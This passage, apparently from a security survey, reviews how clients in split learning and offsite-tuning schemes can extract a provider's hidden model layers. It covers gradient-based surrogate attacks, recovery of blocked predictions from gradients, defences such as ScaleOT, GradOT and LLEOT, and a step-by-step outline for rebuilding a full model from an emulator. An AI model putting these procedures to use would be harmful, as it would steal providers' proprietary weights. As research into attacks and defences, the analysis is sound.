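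*Craft* needs no real images. The client starts from random noise, picks a class, and asks the provider for the gradient. Because the client knows its own layers, it can backpropagate the gradient to the pixels and adjust them to lower the loss. After 20 or 50 such steps, it has an image that the victim assigns to that class with high confidence, although a person might see only noise. The client then trains the surrogate on many of these images and their classes. Twenty steps worked better than fifty, possibly because the same number of queries then produces more images. At 20 steps per image, 100,000 queries produce 5,000 images.

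*GAN* replaces the separate images with a generator, a network that turns random numbers and a class label into an image. The returned gradients train the generator to produce images with a low loss. Trained on this loss alone, the generator makes nearly the same image every time, so Li and colleagues add a term that rewards variety.

*Gradient matching* trains the surrogate to return the same gradients as the victim. With $\hat S$ for the surrogate's version of the hidden layers, it minimises

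$$\mathcal{L}_{GM} = \big\lVert \nabla_x \mathcal{L}(\hat S(C(x)), y) - \nabla_x \mathcal{L}(S(C(x)), y) \big\rVert_2^2$$

The client submits each image with several different labels to get more information from it. The images come from CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 other classes.

*Train* assumes that the client has 1,000 of the victim's 50,000 training images. The client trains the surrogate on them in the ordinary way and sends the provider no queries.

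*SoftTrain* uses the same 1,000 images and also collects the gradient of each image under all ten labels. If the gradient for a wrong label points in a similar direction to the gradient for the right label, the attack treats the two classes as similar and gives the wrong class a small share of the target. For example, the target for a picture of a truck might include a small share for "car".

As a baseline, Li and colleagues trained all 11 layers from scratch on the 1,000 images. Each cell below gives the surrogate's accuracy and then its fidelity, in percent.

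| Attack | Data the client needs | 2 hidden layers | 5 hidden layers | 8 hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craft | None | 91.64 / 98.23 | 83.46 / 86.32 | 35.48 / 36.11 |
| GAN | None | 91.86 / 98.42 | 84.93 / 87.49 | 18.82 / 18.62 |
| Gradient matching | Related images | 92.02 / 99.87 | 80.28 / 84.33 | 12.45 / 12.63 |
| Train | 1,000 training images | 92.05 / 99.29 | 90.82 / 94.84 | 70.28 / 71.79 |
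| SoftTrain | 1,000 training images | 91.99 / 99.10 | 90.48 / 94.67 | 71.32 / 72.45 |
| Baseline, nothing disclosed | 1,000 training images | 49.64 / 50.62 | 49.64 / 50.62 | 49.64 / 50.62 |

With two hidden layers, every attack matches the victim's accuracy to within about a quarter of a percentage point. With eight, the attacks without training images are much less accurate. Gradient matching does barely better than guessing, which would get 10 percent right.

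Li and colleagues measured the surrogates' accuracy and agreement with the victim, but did not check whether their weights resembled the victim's. A surrogate can be used to attack the victim even if they share no weights. Li and colleagues used the surrogates from Train to compute small changes to images, meant to make the victim misclassify them. One standard method, which tries to force a particular wrong answer, succeeded every time with five hidden layers and 34.2 percent of the time with eight.

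### The client's own layers do much of the work

Train and the baseline use the same 1,000 images, and neither sends a query. With five hidden layers, Train reaches 90.82 percent and the baseline 49.64 percent. The 41-point difference comes from the six layers that the provider gave the client as part of the protocol. Those layers learned from all 50,000 images to detect useful features, such as edges and shapes, and learning to sort those features into ten classes takes far fewer examples than learning to detect them. With eight hidden layers, the client has only three layers, and the advantage over the baseline shrinks to 21 points.

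Train's fidelity is surprisingly high for an attack that doesn't inspect the hidden layers. The surrogate classifies at most 90.82 percent of the images correctly but agrees with the victim on 94.84 percent. The two models therefore give the same wrong answer on at least 4 percent of the images, which is about half of the victim's mistakes. Some images are hard for any model, but the shared features probably also explain some of these shared errors.

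A provider can't stop this attack by limiting or blurring the gradients, because the client already has what it needs by the time training begins. Train does require suitable data. Li and colleagues also tried it with images from only some of the ten classes. With five hidden layers, accuracy was 88.90 percent when the client had images from five classes and 79.30 percent when it had images from two.

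The attack is weaker evidence about secrecy when the client has a large labelled dataset, because such a client could train a good classifier without the provider and would gain little by copying the provider's layers. Clients with little data gain the most, and they are also the ones that most need someone else's model.

### What the gradients add

A client with no training images can learn only from gradients, which are enough to build a surrogate with more than 80 percent accuracy for up to five hidden layers. Gradients also bring the surrogate closer to the victim's behaviour, because matching them reproduces the victim's errors as well as its correct answers, whereas Train fits only the correct answers. Gradient matching has the highest fidelity in the table, 99.87 percent with two hidden layers, so the surrogate's predictions differed from the victim's on 13 of 10,000 images.

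Li and colleagues assume that the provider never returns predictions, and they advise providers to block them. When they allowed predictions, older extraction attacks copied the hidden layers well, even when there were many. An attacker with only noise to use as inputs successfully copied five hidden layers after two million queries.

Gradients can reveal the predictions, which weakens this block. Suppose a frozen classifier with two classes gives class A a probability of 0.8. With the standard cross-entropy loss, the gradient at the output scores is (−0.2, 0.2) if the client sends label A and (0.8, −0.8) if it sends label B. The hidden layers apply the same linear map to both, turning them into vectors with more entries. The client therefore receives two gradients that point in opposite directions, one four times as long as the other. From this 4 to 1 ratio, it can calculate the probability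 as 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8.

The same works for more classes. The gradient that comes back for label $k$ is again $g_k = J^{\top}(p - e_k)$, with $p$ the list of predicted probabilities, so

$$\sum_k p_k\, g_k = J^{\top}\Big(p \sum_k p_k - \sum_k p_k e_k\Big) = J^{\top}(p - p) = 0$$

If each gradient is multiplied by the predicted probability of its class, the results add up to zero. With ten classes and activations hundreds of numbers wide, normally only one set of probabilities that adds up to 1 will do this. A client that submits each image ten times, once with each label, could therefore work out the blocked prediction, provided the model's weights don't change between submissions and the gradients are precise enough. SoftTrain already collects these ten gradients but uses only the angles between them, and Li and colleagues did not test the full calculation. Language models are safer from it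 because they choose among tens of thousands of tokens, and all the scores depend on a vector only a few thousand numbers wide, so many different sets of probabilities would cancel the gradients.

Blocking the client's access to predictions is also hard to sustain in practice. A client usually fine-tunes a model in order to use it, and it can't use a two-part model without the provider's predictions. In a U-shaped split, the provider can't block the predictions because the client computes them on its own machine.

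### Fewer queries, other architectures and harder tasks

A limit on queries weakens the gradient attacks but doesn't stop them. When Li and colleagues cut the number of queries from 100,000 to 10,000, with five hidden layers, accuracy fell from 83.46 to 76.67 percent for Craft, from 84.93 to 80.57 for GAN and from 80.28 to 65.77 for gradient matching. A tighter limit would hinder ordinary customers, since training on 1,000 images for ten passes already requires 10,000 gradients. The attacks also need little computing power at this scale. Against eight hidden layers, Train took about five minutes on one consumer graphics card, and gradient matching, the slowest attack, took about an hour and a half.

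Hiding the architecture doesn't help the provider much either. Li and colleagues gave the surrogate one layer more or fewer than the victim, or made its layers twice or half as wide. Train and SoftTrain lost less than a point of accuracy. Craft sometimes did slightly better than with the true architecture, while GAN lost between 4 and 15 points. Only gradient matching failed, with accuracies between 11 and 18 percent.

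The type of task matters more. The table below shows accuracies for the three attacks that need no training images, with two and then five hidden layers. FEMNIST contains handwritten letters and digits in 62 classes. MobileNetV2 is a more modern image network than VGG-11, and each of its blocks counts as a layer here.

| Network and task | Victim | Craft | GAN | Gradient matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
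| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 91.89 | 91.64 / 83.46 | 91.86 / 84.93 | 92.02 / 80.28 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-100 | 68.64 | 66.44 / 15.40 | 56.54 / 6.69 | 68.76 / 1.28 |
| VGG-11, FEMNIST | 74.62 | 53.20 / 40.50 | 10.59 / 4.02 | 56.67 / 3.78 |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 93.82 | 92.29 / 61.08 | 92.67 / 57.61 | 93.20 / 91.86 |

With 100 classes, all three attacks collapse at five hidden layers. On CIFAR-100, where 1,000 images come to about ten per class, Train's accuracy ends up more than 20 points below the victim's. On ImageNet, a far larger and more varied collection of photographs, Li and colleagues report a gap of about 10 points even with two hidden layers.

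There are exceptions. Gradient matching does better on MobileNetV2 than on VGG-11, staying within two points of the victim at five hidden blocks. On FEMNIST with five hidden layers, SoftTrain reaches 74.46 percent and Train reaches 67.70 percent, so in that case the gradients do help a client that has training images. These results would make it hard to predict how well a given attack would do on a new model.

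### Weights that change during training

When a model is trained from scratch, the same query returns very different gradients at different times. Li and colleagues tested this with ten ordinary clients and started the gradient attacks at epoch 160 of 200, when the model had begun to settle. With five hidden layers, Craft fell to 35.58 percent, GAN to 40.03 and gradient matching to 12.13. The attackers' noise and false labels also lowered the victim model's accuracy by two to three points. Train, which doesn't depend on gradients, still reached 89.86 percent, although it had 5,000 images in this test.

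*EMGAN* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a stronger attack that begins training the surrogate at the start of the victim's training instead of near the end. It rotates among several generators to keep the fake images varied, and mixes the fake images with real ones or with one another. Against five hidden layers of VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, it reached 81.3 percent with no real images, compared with 45.5 percent for the GAN attack. With 50 real images, it reached about 83.7 percent, compared with 71.7 percent for Train.

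In the *EMGAN* experiments, the changing weights even helped the attacker. A surrogate trained from the beginning against a changing victim learned more slowly than one trained against a fixed victim, but ended up more accurate, probably because the victim's changing gradients produce a wider range of fake images. A provider therefore shouldn't rely on weight updates to protect its layers. Fine-tuning updates are small anyway, especially if the provider freezes its original weights and trains only a LoRA adapter, as in several of the split language-model systems in Liu and colleagues' survey.

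### A penalty on the disclosed layers

Because the client's own layers reveal so much, Li and colleagues tried to make them less useful by adding an L1 penalty to those layers while training the victim. The penalty, which is proportional to the absolute size of the weights, pushes many of them towards zero and limits the features the layers can extract. The results below are for five hidden layers and a Train attack with 1,000 images.

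| Penalty strength | Victim's accuracy | Surrogate's accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.71 | 90.23 | 94.73 |
| 0.00005 | 90.43 | 87.45 | 91.10 |
| 0.0001 | 88.37 | 82.18 | 86.01 |
| 0.0002 | 85.00 | 76.45 | 80.78 |

The strongest penalty widens the gap between victim and surrogate from 1.5 to 8.6 points, but the provider's model loses 6.7 points. The trade-off is worse with four hidden layers, where the provider's model loses 8.5 points under the same penalty and the surrogate still comes within 2.4 points of the weakened victim.

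This would be difficult to apply to an existing large language model. Before serving any clients, the provider would have to retrain the layers it hands out and adjust the rest of the model to their poorer features. Li and colleagues also tested the penalty only against Train, so its effect on an attacker that uses gradients is unclear.

### Hiding more layers exposes the client's data

A provider can defend its part of the model by hiding more layers, but this puts the client's data at greater risk. The activations that leave a short client-side model are still close to the original data, and the provider can use them to reconstruct it. Li and colleagues measured this by the average squared difference between a client's images and the provider's reconstructions, so a lower number means a better reconstruction. The error fell from 0.0217 to 0.0114 when the provider hid five layers of VGG-11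 instead of four. Hiding the fifth layer lowered the Train surrogate's accuracy only from 91.02 to 90.23 percent.

The rule for choosing the split in *EMGAN* illustrates this conflict. The model's owner gives clients as few layers as possible while keeping the error in reconstructing their pictures above 0.025. For VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, the client gets six layers and the provider keeps five. At that split, Train already comes within about one percentage point of the victim's accuracy. Hiding eight layers would make the model safer but leave the client's pictures much more exposed.

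With language models, the client's text remains exposed even when the client holds many layers. Politis and Pappas (2026), in *LLM-Attack Suite*, fine-tuned the 12-block GPT-2 on passages of 32 tokens. Their attacker read the activations and gradients that crossed the split and had the publicly released version of the client's layers. A provider knows at least as much. The attacker recovered 98.29 percent of the tokens with three blocks on the client's side and 97.38 percent with six, although the share of passages it recovered without error dropped from 55.51 to 37.77 percent.

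Politis and Pappas also tried the split at every depth while compressing the activations from 768 numbers to between 64 and 256. With the simplest compression, the attacker recovered 59 percent of tokens after the first block, 51 percent after the sixth and 19 percent after the eleventh, where the provider has only one block left to hide.

Giving clients a few more blocks does little to protect their text, so a provider of language models may as well keep nearly all of them. Clients then need other ways to protect their text. The important case for weight secrecy is therefore a model with most of its blocks hidden, and the image attacks did worst on such models.

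### Has anyone tried this on a language model?

Most research on split language models, like most research on split training, treats the server as the attacker. Liu and colleagues' survey divides attacks into seven groups. Clients are the attackers mainly in two of them, data poisoning and backdoors, where they try to corrupt the model or plant hidden behaviour in it.

Individual papers fit the same pattern. Chen, Qin and colleagues mention that vendors consider the weights valuable property, but study a curious server that reconstructs the client's training text. In *What Does the Server See?* (2026), a server that knows the whole model uses a client's activations to recover the client's prompts. *Unleashing the Tiger* (2020) includes a malicious client, but that client uses the shared model to generate typical examples of other clients' private data.

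The closest thing to an attack on the provider is a component of *LLM-Attack Suite* called "body-extraction". It trains a copy of the server's layers on the server's answers to queries, then measures how similar the copy's weights are to the originals. But the paper's main experiments are about recovering the client's text, and Politis and Pappas warn that including a component in the suite doesn't validate it on a real model. No one seems to have published a demonstration of a client extracting the provider's transformer layers in either two-part or U-shaped split fine-tuning.

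The image results are a poor guide to how such an attempt would turn out. In the split of LLaMA2-chat-7B described above, the provider hides 28 of 32 blocks, or 88 percent. Li and colleagues' gradient attacks failed when the provider hid 8 of 11 layers, or 73 percent, on a task with only ten possible answers. Train would also be much less effective, because the client would have only four blocks and would have to train 28 new ones on its own text, which amounts to building most of a language model from scratch.

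On the other hand, all of Li and colleagues' attackers worked without outputs, and a U-shaped client gets an output vector for every token. It could train a copy $\hat f_B$ of the hidden part directly on the messages it has saved, by minimising

$$\big\lVert \hat f_B(s_A) - s_B \big\rVert^2 + \lambda \left\lVert \left(\frac{\partial \hat f_B}{\partial s_A}\right)^{\!\top} g - \nabla_{s_A} \mathcal{L} \right\rVert^2$$

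The first term makes the copy's outputs match the provider's, the second does the same for the gradients, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Each token then supplies thousands of target values, whereas ordinary training on text supplies only the correct next token. The copy should therefore need less training than a new model, but no one has measured how much less, or how good the copy would be after the few million tokens of a typical fine-tuning job.

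The origin of the hidden model could matter even more. Chen, Qin and colleagues found that fine-tuning changes a language model so little that an attack on the client's text works almost as well with the public, pre-trained version as with the fine-tuned one. If the provider built its hidden model by fine-tuning a public one, a client trying to recover the weights could likewise start from the public weights and would only have to learn the difference.

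A provider would have trouble noticing such a client, because an honest-but-curious one sends nothing unusual. Liu and colleagues describe SafeSplit, which looks for malicious clients by tracking how each one's training changes the server's layers, but a client that copies a frozen model doesn't change them. Even strange-looking queries may be innocent. *Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning* describes a scheme in which honest clients deliberately distort their activations to keep the provider from reading their text. If a provider accepts these distorted activations, it would be harder to detect probes designed to map its layers.

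## What does an emulator disclose when it is handed over?

Offsite tuning gives the client some of the hidden model's weights before any attack begins. The attack by Zheng, Chen and Dong needed 268,088 queries to recover a single small transformer block. An offsite-tuning client can receive a dozen or more full-size blocks in one file, with no queries or rounding errors. Which weights stay secret depends on how the provider compresses the middle of the model. Designers of these schemes judge that compression by how badly the emulator performs, which is a poor guide to how much of the original model the emulator contains.

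### Building the emulator

In papers on offsite tuning, a layer means a whole transformer block. Xiao and colleagues tune a model in five steps:

1. The provider divides the model into three parts. The first few layers, $A_1$, and the last few, $A_2$, form the adapter. The frozen middle, $E$, contains everything between them.
2. The provider shortens the middle by dropping layers at regular intervals, always keeping its first and last layer. If the middle has $m$ layers and $k$ of them are to stay, the provider keeps layers number

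$$i_j = \left\lfloor j \cdot \frac{m-1}{k-1} \right\rfloor, \qquad j = 0, 1, \dots, k-1,$$

   counting from zero. The result is the emulator, $E^*$.

3. If the provider has enough computing power, it distils the full middle into the emulator, using general text. With $x_i$ for the activation that $A_1$ produces from text sample $i$, the training minimises the mean squared error

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert E^*(x_i) - E(x_i) \rVert^2$$

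4. The client receives $A_1$, $E^*$ and $A_2$ and trains the two outer parts on its own data. The emulator stays frozen, but the gradient for $A_1$ has to pass back through it, so the emulator must resemble the real middle closely enough to push $A_1$ in roughly the right direction.
5. The client returns the trained outer layers, and the provider puts them back around the original middle. The result is the plug-in model, which runs on the provider's machines.

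The client computes the loss itself, so it also needs the parts of the model that turn tokens into vectors and final vectors into predictions. Xiao and colleagues chose to tune layers at both ends of the model because this worked better than tuning the same number at one end.

### Twenty layers out of 48

GPT2-XL, one of the models Xiao and colleagues tested, has 48 layers with about 30.7 million weights each. In their "2-16-2" setup, the client receives two outer layers from the start, 16 emulator layers, and two outer layers from the end. These 20 layers have about 615 million weights in total.

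The four outer layers are exact copies of the provider's. The 16 emulator layers also start as exact copies, but distillation then changes them. Xiao and colleagues distilled them in one pass over a thirtieth of the Pile, a large text collection, and don't report how far the weights moved. The weights must change somewhat, because each layer has to compensate for the dropped layers beside it, but they may still be close to the originals.

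Without distillation, the 16 emulator layers stay unchanged, so the client gets all 20 layers exactly as they are in the provider's model. Xiao and colleagues used undistilled emulators for their two largest models because they lacked the computing power to distil them.

| Model | Emulator | Exact original layers | Altered layers | Withheld layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL (48 layers) | Distilled | 4 | 16 | 28 |
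| GPT2-XL (48 layers) | Undistilled | 20 | 0 | 28 |
| OPT-1.3B (24 layers) | Distilled | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| OPT-1.3B (24 layers) | Undistilled | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| OPT-6.7B (32 layers) | Undistilled | 22 | 0 | 10 |
| BLOOM-7.1B (30 layers) | Undistilled | 16 | 0 | 14 |

For OPT-6.7B, the client receives more than two-thirds of the layers without having to do anything. As Xiao and colleagues point out, a provider that owns a commercial model could presumably afford distillation, since it costs a small fraction of the original training.

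### Where the missing layers are

The dropping rule is public, so a client that knows the depth of the full model can work out where each emulator layer belongs. In GPT2-XL, the middle runs from layer 3 to layer 46. The rule keeps layers 3, 5, 8, 11, 14, 17, 20, 23, 25 and so on up to 46, leaving gaps of one or two withheld layers. In OPT-6.7B, each of the ten withheld layers sits alone between two layers that the client has.

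This doesn't make a missing layer easy to solve for. The first missing layer in OPT-6.7B is layer 5. The client knows layers 1 to 4, including its own changes to the first two, so it can calculate exactly what enters layer 5 of the plug-in model for any text, but it never sees that layer's output. The plug-in model's answers reflect the combined effect of all ten missing layers, and the attacks on single blocks need that block's own output.

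In *Navigating the Designs of Privacy-Preserving Fine-tuning for Large Language Models*, Shi, Ouyang and Wang (2025) propose a variant of offsite tuning meant to keep the client's text private during and after training. The client keeps the tuned outer layers and sends only activations to the provider, which runs the real middle layers and returns the result for the client's last layers to process. Using the model then works like a U-shaped split, except that the client also has an emulator made from some of the hidden layers. In their test with OPT-6.7B, the client held six outer layers and a 14-layer emulator, and the provider withheld 12 layers. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the emulator leaks information about the base model. They use the number of shared layers as a rough measure of exposure and leave the emulator's own risk to future work.

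The position of the disclosed layers may matter as well as their number. In *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment*, Huang, Li and colleagues studied which layers to hide when a customer runs the rest of a model on its own machines. Distillation attacks replicated models when only the top layer, nearest the output, was hidden. Hiding the same number of bottom layers, nearest the input, gave stronger protection. Offsite tuning always hands over the bottom layers, because the client has to train them. Huang and colleagues did not test emulators, so their result is only a hint that offsite tuning may withhold the wrong part of the model.

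### Protection as a gap in performance

Xiao and colleagues set three conditions for successful offsite tuning. The plug-in model must outperform the untuned full model, since otherwise the tuning achieved nothing. It must perform nearly as well as a full model tuned in the ordinary way. It must also outperform the tuned emulator, because otherwise clients "would be happy to just use the fine-tuned emulator".

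Only the last condition protects the provider. Xiao and colleagues check it by measuring perplexity on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity is $e^{\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the model's average loss per token, and lower values mean better predictions. A perplexity of 15 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely tokens.

| Model | Full model, untuned | Tuned emulator | Plug-in model | Full model, tuned |
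|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 20.44 | 17.64 | 14.94 | 13.58 |
| OPT-1.3B | 31.48 | 15.54 | 13.15 | 12.52 |

For both models, the tuned emulator's perplexity is about 18 percent higher than the plug-in model's, a difference of 0.17 in loss per token. Xiao and colleagues conclude from gaps like these that the provider's model stays private.

Less reassuringly, the table also shows that both tuned emulators predict this text better than the provider's full model did before tuning. The client can keep the emulator and run it without the provider, so it has a specialised model that performs better than the provider's original on the client's own task, though not better than the plug-in model.

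On some tasks there is hardly any gap between the tuned emulator and the plug-in model. With GPT2-XL, the emulator scores 24.0 percent and the plug-in model 28.2 percent on OpenBookQA, a science quiz, but on SciQ, another science quiz, they score 92.7 and 93.2 percent. With the image model EVA, the emulator classifies 99.52 percent of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly and the plug-in model 99.63 percent. Xiao and colleagues suggest that large and small image models differ little on such datasets. That is probably right, but it means that the gap depends on how difficult the test is. The GPT2-XL client starts with the same emulator, and so the same information about the hidden weights, whether it trains for OpenBookQA or SciQ.

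The gap makes sense as a commercial test, because a client whose emulator is as good as the plug-in model has no reason to pay for the plug-in model. The test also rules out some bad designs. When Xiao and colleagues made emulators by rounding the middle layers' weights or zeroing some of them, the gap was not significant, so they preferred dropping layers.

### Why a gap does not limit what an attacker can reconstruct

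A model can perform terribly and still contain almost all of the original weights, so the gap in performance is not enough to show that they are protected. The best argument that it does protect them is that a weak emulator may contain less of the model's knowledge, which Shi and colleagues cautiously suggest might make the base model harder to reverse-engineer. But suppose the provider takes the small network from the first section, $y = 3h_1 - h_2$, and changes the 3 to −3 before sending it out. For the input (1, 1), the hidden neurons still produce (1, 2), but the output is −5 instead of 1. The altered network is useless, yet five of its six weights are right. If the client knows which weight is wrong, they can recover it from the provider's correct answer for this one input, because $w \times 1 - 2 = 1$ means that $w = 3$.

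A surrogate can also perform as well as the original without sharing its weights. So the size of the performance gap between them doesn't show whether the weights have leaked.

Distillation narrows the perplexity gap between the tuned emulator and the plug-in model, which leaves the provider less well protected by that measure, but it also gives the client fewer exact original layers. For GPT2-XL, the gap falls from nearly 11 (30.48 for the emulator and 19.69 for the plug-in model) to 2.7, while the number of exact layers falls from 20 to 4. For OPT-1.3B, the gap falls from 3.81 to 2.39 and the number of exact layers from 12 to 4.

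The gap was also measured with a cooperative client. In the tests by Xiao and colleagues, the client trains only the outer layers, which contain 123 million of the roughly 615 million weights in the GPT2-XL layers it holds, and leaves the emulator frozen. The protocol calls for this, but nothing prevents a client that has the file from training every layer, inserting new layers where the missing ones belong, or using the emulator as the starting point for a copy of the full model. A score obtained under the protocol is therefore not an upper limit on what such a client could achieve.

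An incomplete model can still help an attacker, as an experiment on a different kind of system shows. *Gecko* (2026) studies private inference, in which a customer gets a model's predictions without revealing its own data. In one test, the provider protected only some of the neurons in the first two layers and exposed the remaining weights. The exposed part could no longer predict accurately on its own, but it raised the accuracy of an extraction attack with 5,000 queries by 43 to 44 percentage points over an attack on a fully protected model. The attacker also had other useful data and could query the real model, as an offsite-tuning client can once the plug-in model is running.

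Xiao and colleagues claim less in their discussion of limitations than in their results. They write that they have not fully shown that the method avoids leaking information about the model, and they call for research into reconstructing the full model from the emulator and adapter. Designers of later schemes have mostly worked on widening the performance gap instead.

### ScaleOT sends most of the layers

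*ScaleOT* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2024) replaces some layers with small substitutes, called harmonizers, instead of just removing them. Each harmonizer is a narrow two-matrix network. For GPT2-XL, it has about 200,000 weights, less than one percent of a normal layer.

The provider decides which layers to replace by repeatedly swapping half of the model's layers for harmonizers and measuring the loss. A layer's importance score rises when a combination that keeps it has a lower loss than average. The most important layer in each quarter of the model joins the adapter and goes to the client intact. By default, the provider withholds the least important 25 percent of all layers and puts harmonizers in their place.

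In GPT2-XL, this means withholding 12 layers and sending 36, whereas Xiao and colleagues' version sends 20. The package contains 1.27 billion of the model's 1.64 billion parameters. Before tuning, the emulator averages 39.8 percent on eight question-answering benchmarks, against 41.9 percent for the full model. After tuning, the gap between the emulator and the plug-in model is 1.6 points.

To widen the gap, Yao and colleagues compress the attention weights in the emulator's original layers. They use the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple patterns in order of strength, and keep only the strongest. A small example shows what this reveals:

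$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The provider sends the first matrix on the right and keeps the second. The client can still narrow down the second, because the patterns in this decomposition are perpendicular to one another. Here, only multiples of the second matrix are perpendicular to the first, so the client has one unknown number to find instead of four. In general, sending the $r$ strongest patterns of an $n$-by-$n$ matrix leaves $(n-r)^2$ unknowns. Yao and colleagues cut the rank, or number of patterns, by 80 percent. For a matrix with 1,600 rows and columns, that leaves about 1.6 million unknowns instead of 2.6 million, so the client still lacks most of the information in the compressed matrices.

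The feed-forward weights, however, stay unchanged because compressing them harmed the plug-in model too. They make up about two-thirds of each GPT2-XL layer. By this count, the client receives about 780 million original weights, more than half of those in the 48 layers.

The benchmark results suggest that training can repair much of the damage from compression. Compressing the attention weights lowers the untuned emulator's average by 9.7 points, from 39.8 to 30.1 percent. After the client tunes the four adapter layers, leaving the compressed layers unchanged, the difference is 3.5 points, 48.5 against 45.0 percent. Yao and colleagues did not test an attacker who also trains the compressed layers, or who tries to restore the missing patterns or the replaced layers. *PrivTune* (2025) reports high success rates for attacks on ScaleOT, but those attacks target the client's text.

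### GradOT puts the gap into the objective

A year later, a largely overlapping team gave the performance gap a formula. Yao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GradOT*, look for compressed weights $\hat w$ that minimise

$$\big|\nabla \ell(\hat w) - \nabla \ell(w)\big| - \lambda\big(\ell(\hat w) - \ell(w)\big)$$

where $w$ stands for the original weights and $\ell$ for the loss. The first term keeps the emulator's gradients close to the full model's, so that the client's adapter will still work when the provider plugs it in. The second is the privacy term. It rewards compression that makes the emulator worse, and $\lambda$ sets how much this counts.

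Trying every possible compression would take too long, so GradOT scores each change $\delta$ to a weight matrix by an approximation:

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial^2 \ell}{\partial w^2}\,\delta \right\rVert_1 - \lambda\, \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w} \cdot \delta$$

The privacy term is now the slope of the loss multiplied by the size of the change. Suppose the loss rises at a rate of 10 with one weight and 0.05 with another. Changing the first weight by 0.01 raises the loss by 0.1, while changing the second by 1 raises it by 0.05. The privacy term is larger for the first change, even though it leaves the client with a weight that is off by only 0.01. The term therefore rewards damage to the emulator's predictions rather than distance from the original weights. The approximation works only when $\delta$ is small, so GradOT always keeps the strongest 5 percent of patterns in each attention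 matrix to stop $\delta$ from growing too large.

Unlike the earlier schemes, GradOT sends something from every layer. In OPT-1.3B, the client receives the first two and last two layers intact. From each of the 20 middle layers, it receives 70 percent of the feed-forward neurons with their original weights and about a fifth of the patterns in each attention matrix. For models with around seven billion parameters, the share of neurons rises to 80 percent.

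The privacy term has a modest effect on the gap between the tuned emulator and the plug-in model. The compression settings determine how many neurons and patterns the client gets, and $\lambda$ influences only which ones. On OpenBookQA, the gap is 3.8 points at the default settings. It falls to 2.4 points when $\lambda$ is set to zero for the attention weights, and to 3.4 when it is set to zero for the feed-forward weights. The test has 500 questions, so these reductions amount to seven questions for the attention weights and two for the feed-forward weights. Raising $\lambda$ for the feed-forward weights to ten times the default hurts the plug-in model more than the emulator, and the gap drops to 1.8 points.

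The GradOT paper compares the schemes on OPT-1.3B. The table below gives its average scores on eight benchmarks, in percent, and the share of original weights that the client receives unchanged. These shares, which follow from each scheme's settings, cover the weight matrices in the model's 24 layers and exclude weights that the provider sends in altered or compressed form.

| Scheme | Original weights sent unchanged | Tuned emulator | Plug-in model | Gap in points |
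|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offsite tuning, distilled | 17% | 46.6 | 49.0 | 2.4 |
| Offsite tuning, undistilled | 50% | 43.2 | 46.5 | 3.3 |
| ScaleOT | 56% | 46.2 | 49.9 | 3.7 |
| GradOT | 56% | 45.0 | 49.8 | 4.8 |

The gap widens as the share of unchanged weights grows. Distilled offsite tuning has the smallest gap, so it looks the least protective by that measure, but it sends the fewest original weights. Its altered layers may still be useful to an attacker, which the gap doesn't measure either. In the GradOT experiments, as in the earlier ones, the client tunes only the adapter and the emulator stays frozen. The GradOT paper does not test whether a client could restore the missing neurons or improve the emulator by training all of it.

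### LLEOT tries to make the emulator useless

*LLEOT* (Zhong, Liang and colleagues, 2026), which proposes the newest of these schemes, argues that existing emulators often keep much of the original model's ability, so clients can misuse them. It distinguishes the privacy of a model's parameters from the privacy of its capabilities and aims to protect both.

Their method, loss landscape elevation, keeps the emulator's loss a fixed margin above the original model's. In the ideal case, with $\theta$ for the adapter's weights and $c$ for the margin,

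$$\hat\ell(\theta) = \ell(\theta) + c \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \nabla_\theta \hat\ell = \nabla_\theta \ell, \qquad e^{\hat\ell(\theta)} = e^{c}\, e^{\ell(\theta)}$$

Adding a constant margin to the loss doesn't change its slope, so the client's adapter learns just as it would with the full model. But the margin raises the perplexity by a factor of e^margin. With a margin of 2, a perplexity of 15 becomes about 111, which makes the emulator of little use for generating text.

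This is a neater solution than GradOT's, because in the ideal case a worse emulator no longer means worse gradients for the adapter. It would deter a client that follows the protocol and then tries to use the tuned emulator as it is. It may not deter a persistent attacker, because the equation only covers changes to the adapter while the emulator stays frozen. If the client also trains the emulator's weights, the equation doesn't rule out a lower loss, and a fixed margin in the loss doesn't determine how far those weights are from the originals. Zhong and colleagues report that their experiments confirm strong adaptation and less misuse of the emulator, but their abstract doesn't mention an attacker who keeps training the emulator or tries to restore the missing layers.

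Raising the emulator's loss also doesn't protect the adapter. In standard offsite tuning, the adapter consists of the model's outer layers, which the client must receive in working order to train. A provider that doesn't want to hand over any readable original layers needs a different approach, such as the obfuscation proposed in *ObfuscaTune* (2024).

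## How much does an emulator shorten the work of copying the full model?

Even a poor emulator can help a client copy the full model if the client keeps training it. The client already holds part of the provider's model, and once the provider has plugged in the client's adapter, the client can query the complete model and train the emulator on its answers. But the client could instead start from a strong open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, so the emulator adds to the danger only if it leads to an equally good copy with less work. No one appears to have measured this directly. Indirect evidence suggests that the answer depends mainly on how far the provider's model is ahead of the public ones.

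### Turning an emulator back into a full-size model

A client that wanted to undo the provider's compression could proceed as follows:

1. It inserts a new layer wherever the provider dropped one. A transformer layer adds its result to its input, so a new layer whose output matrices contain only zeros changes nothing. The enlarged model therefore starts out performing exactly like the emulator.
2. It returns the adapter to the provider without training it. The plug-in model is then identical to the provider's original model, which makes it a teacher for general abilities as well as for the client's own task.
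3. It sends text to the plug-in model and records the answers, if possible with the probability of every next token.
4. It trains the enlarged model to give the same probabilities. With $p(t \mid x_i)$ for the teacher's probability of token $t$ after text $x_i$, and $\hat p$ for the copy's, it minimises

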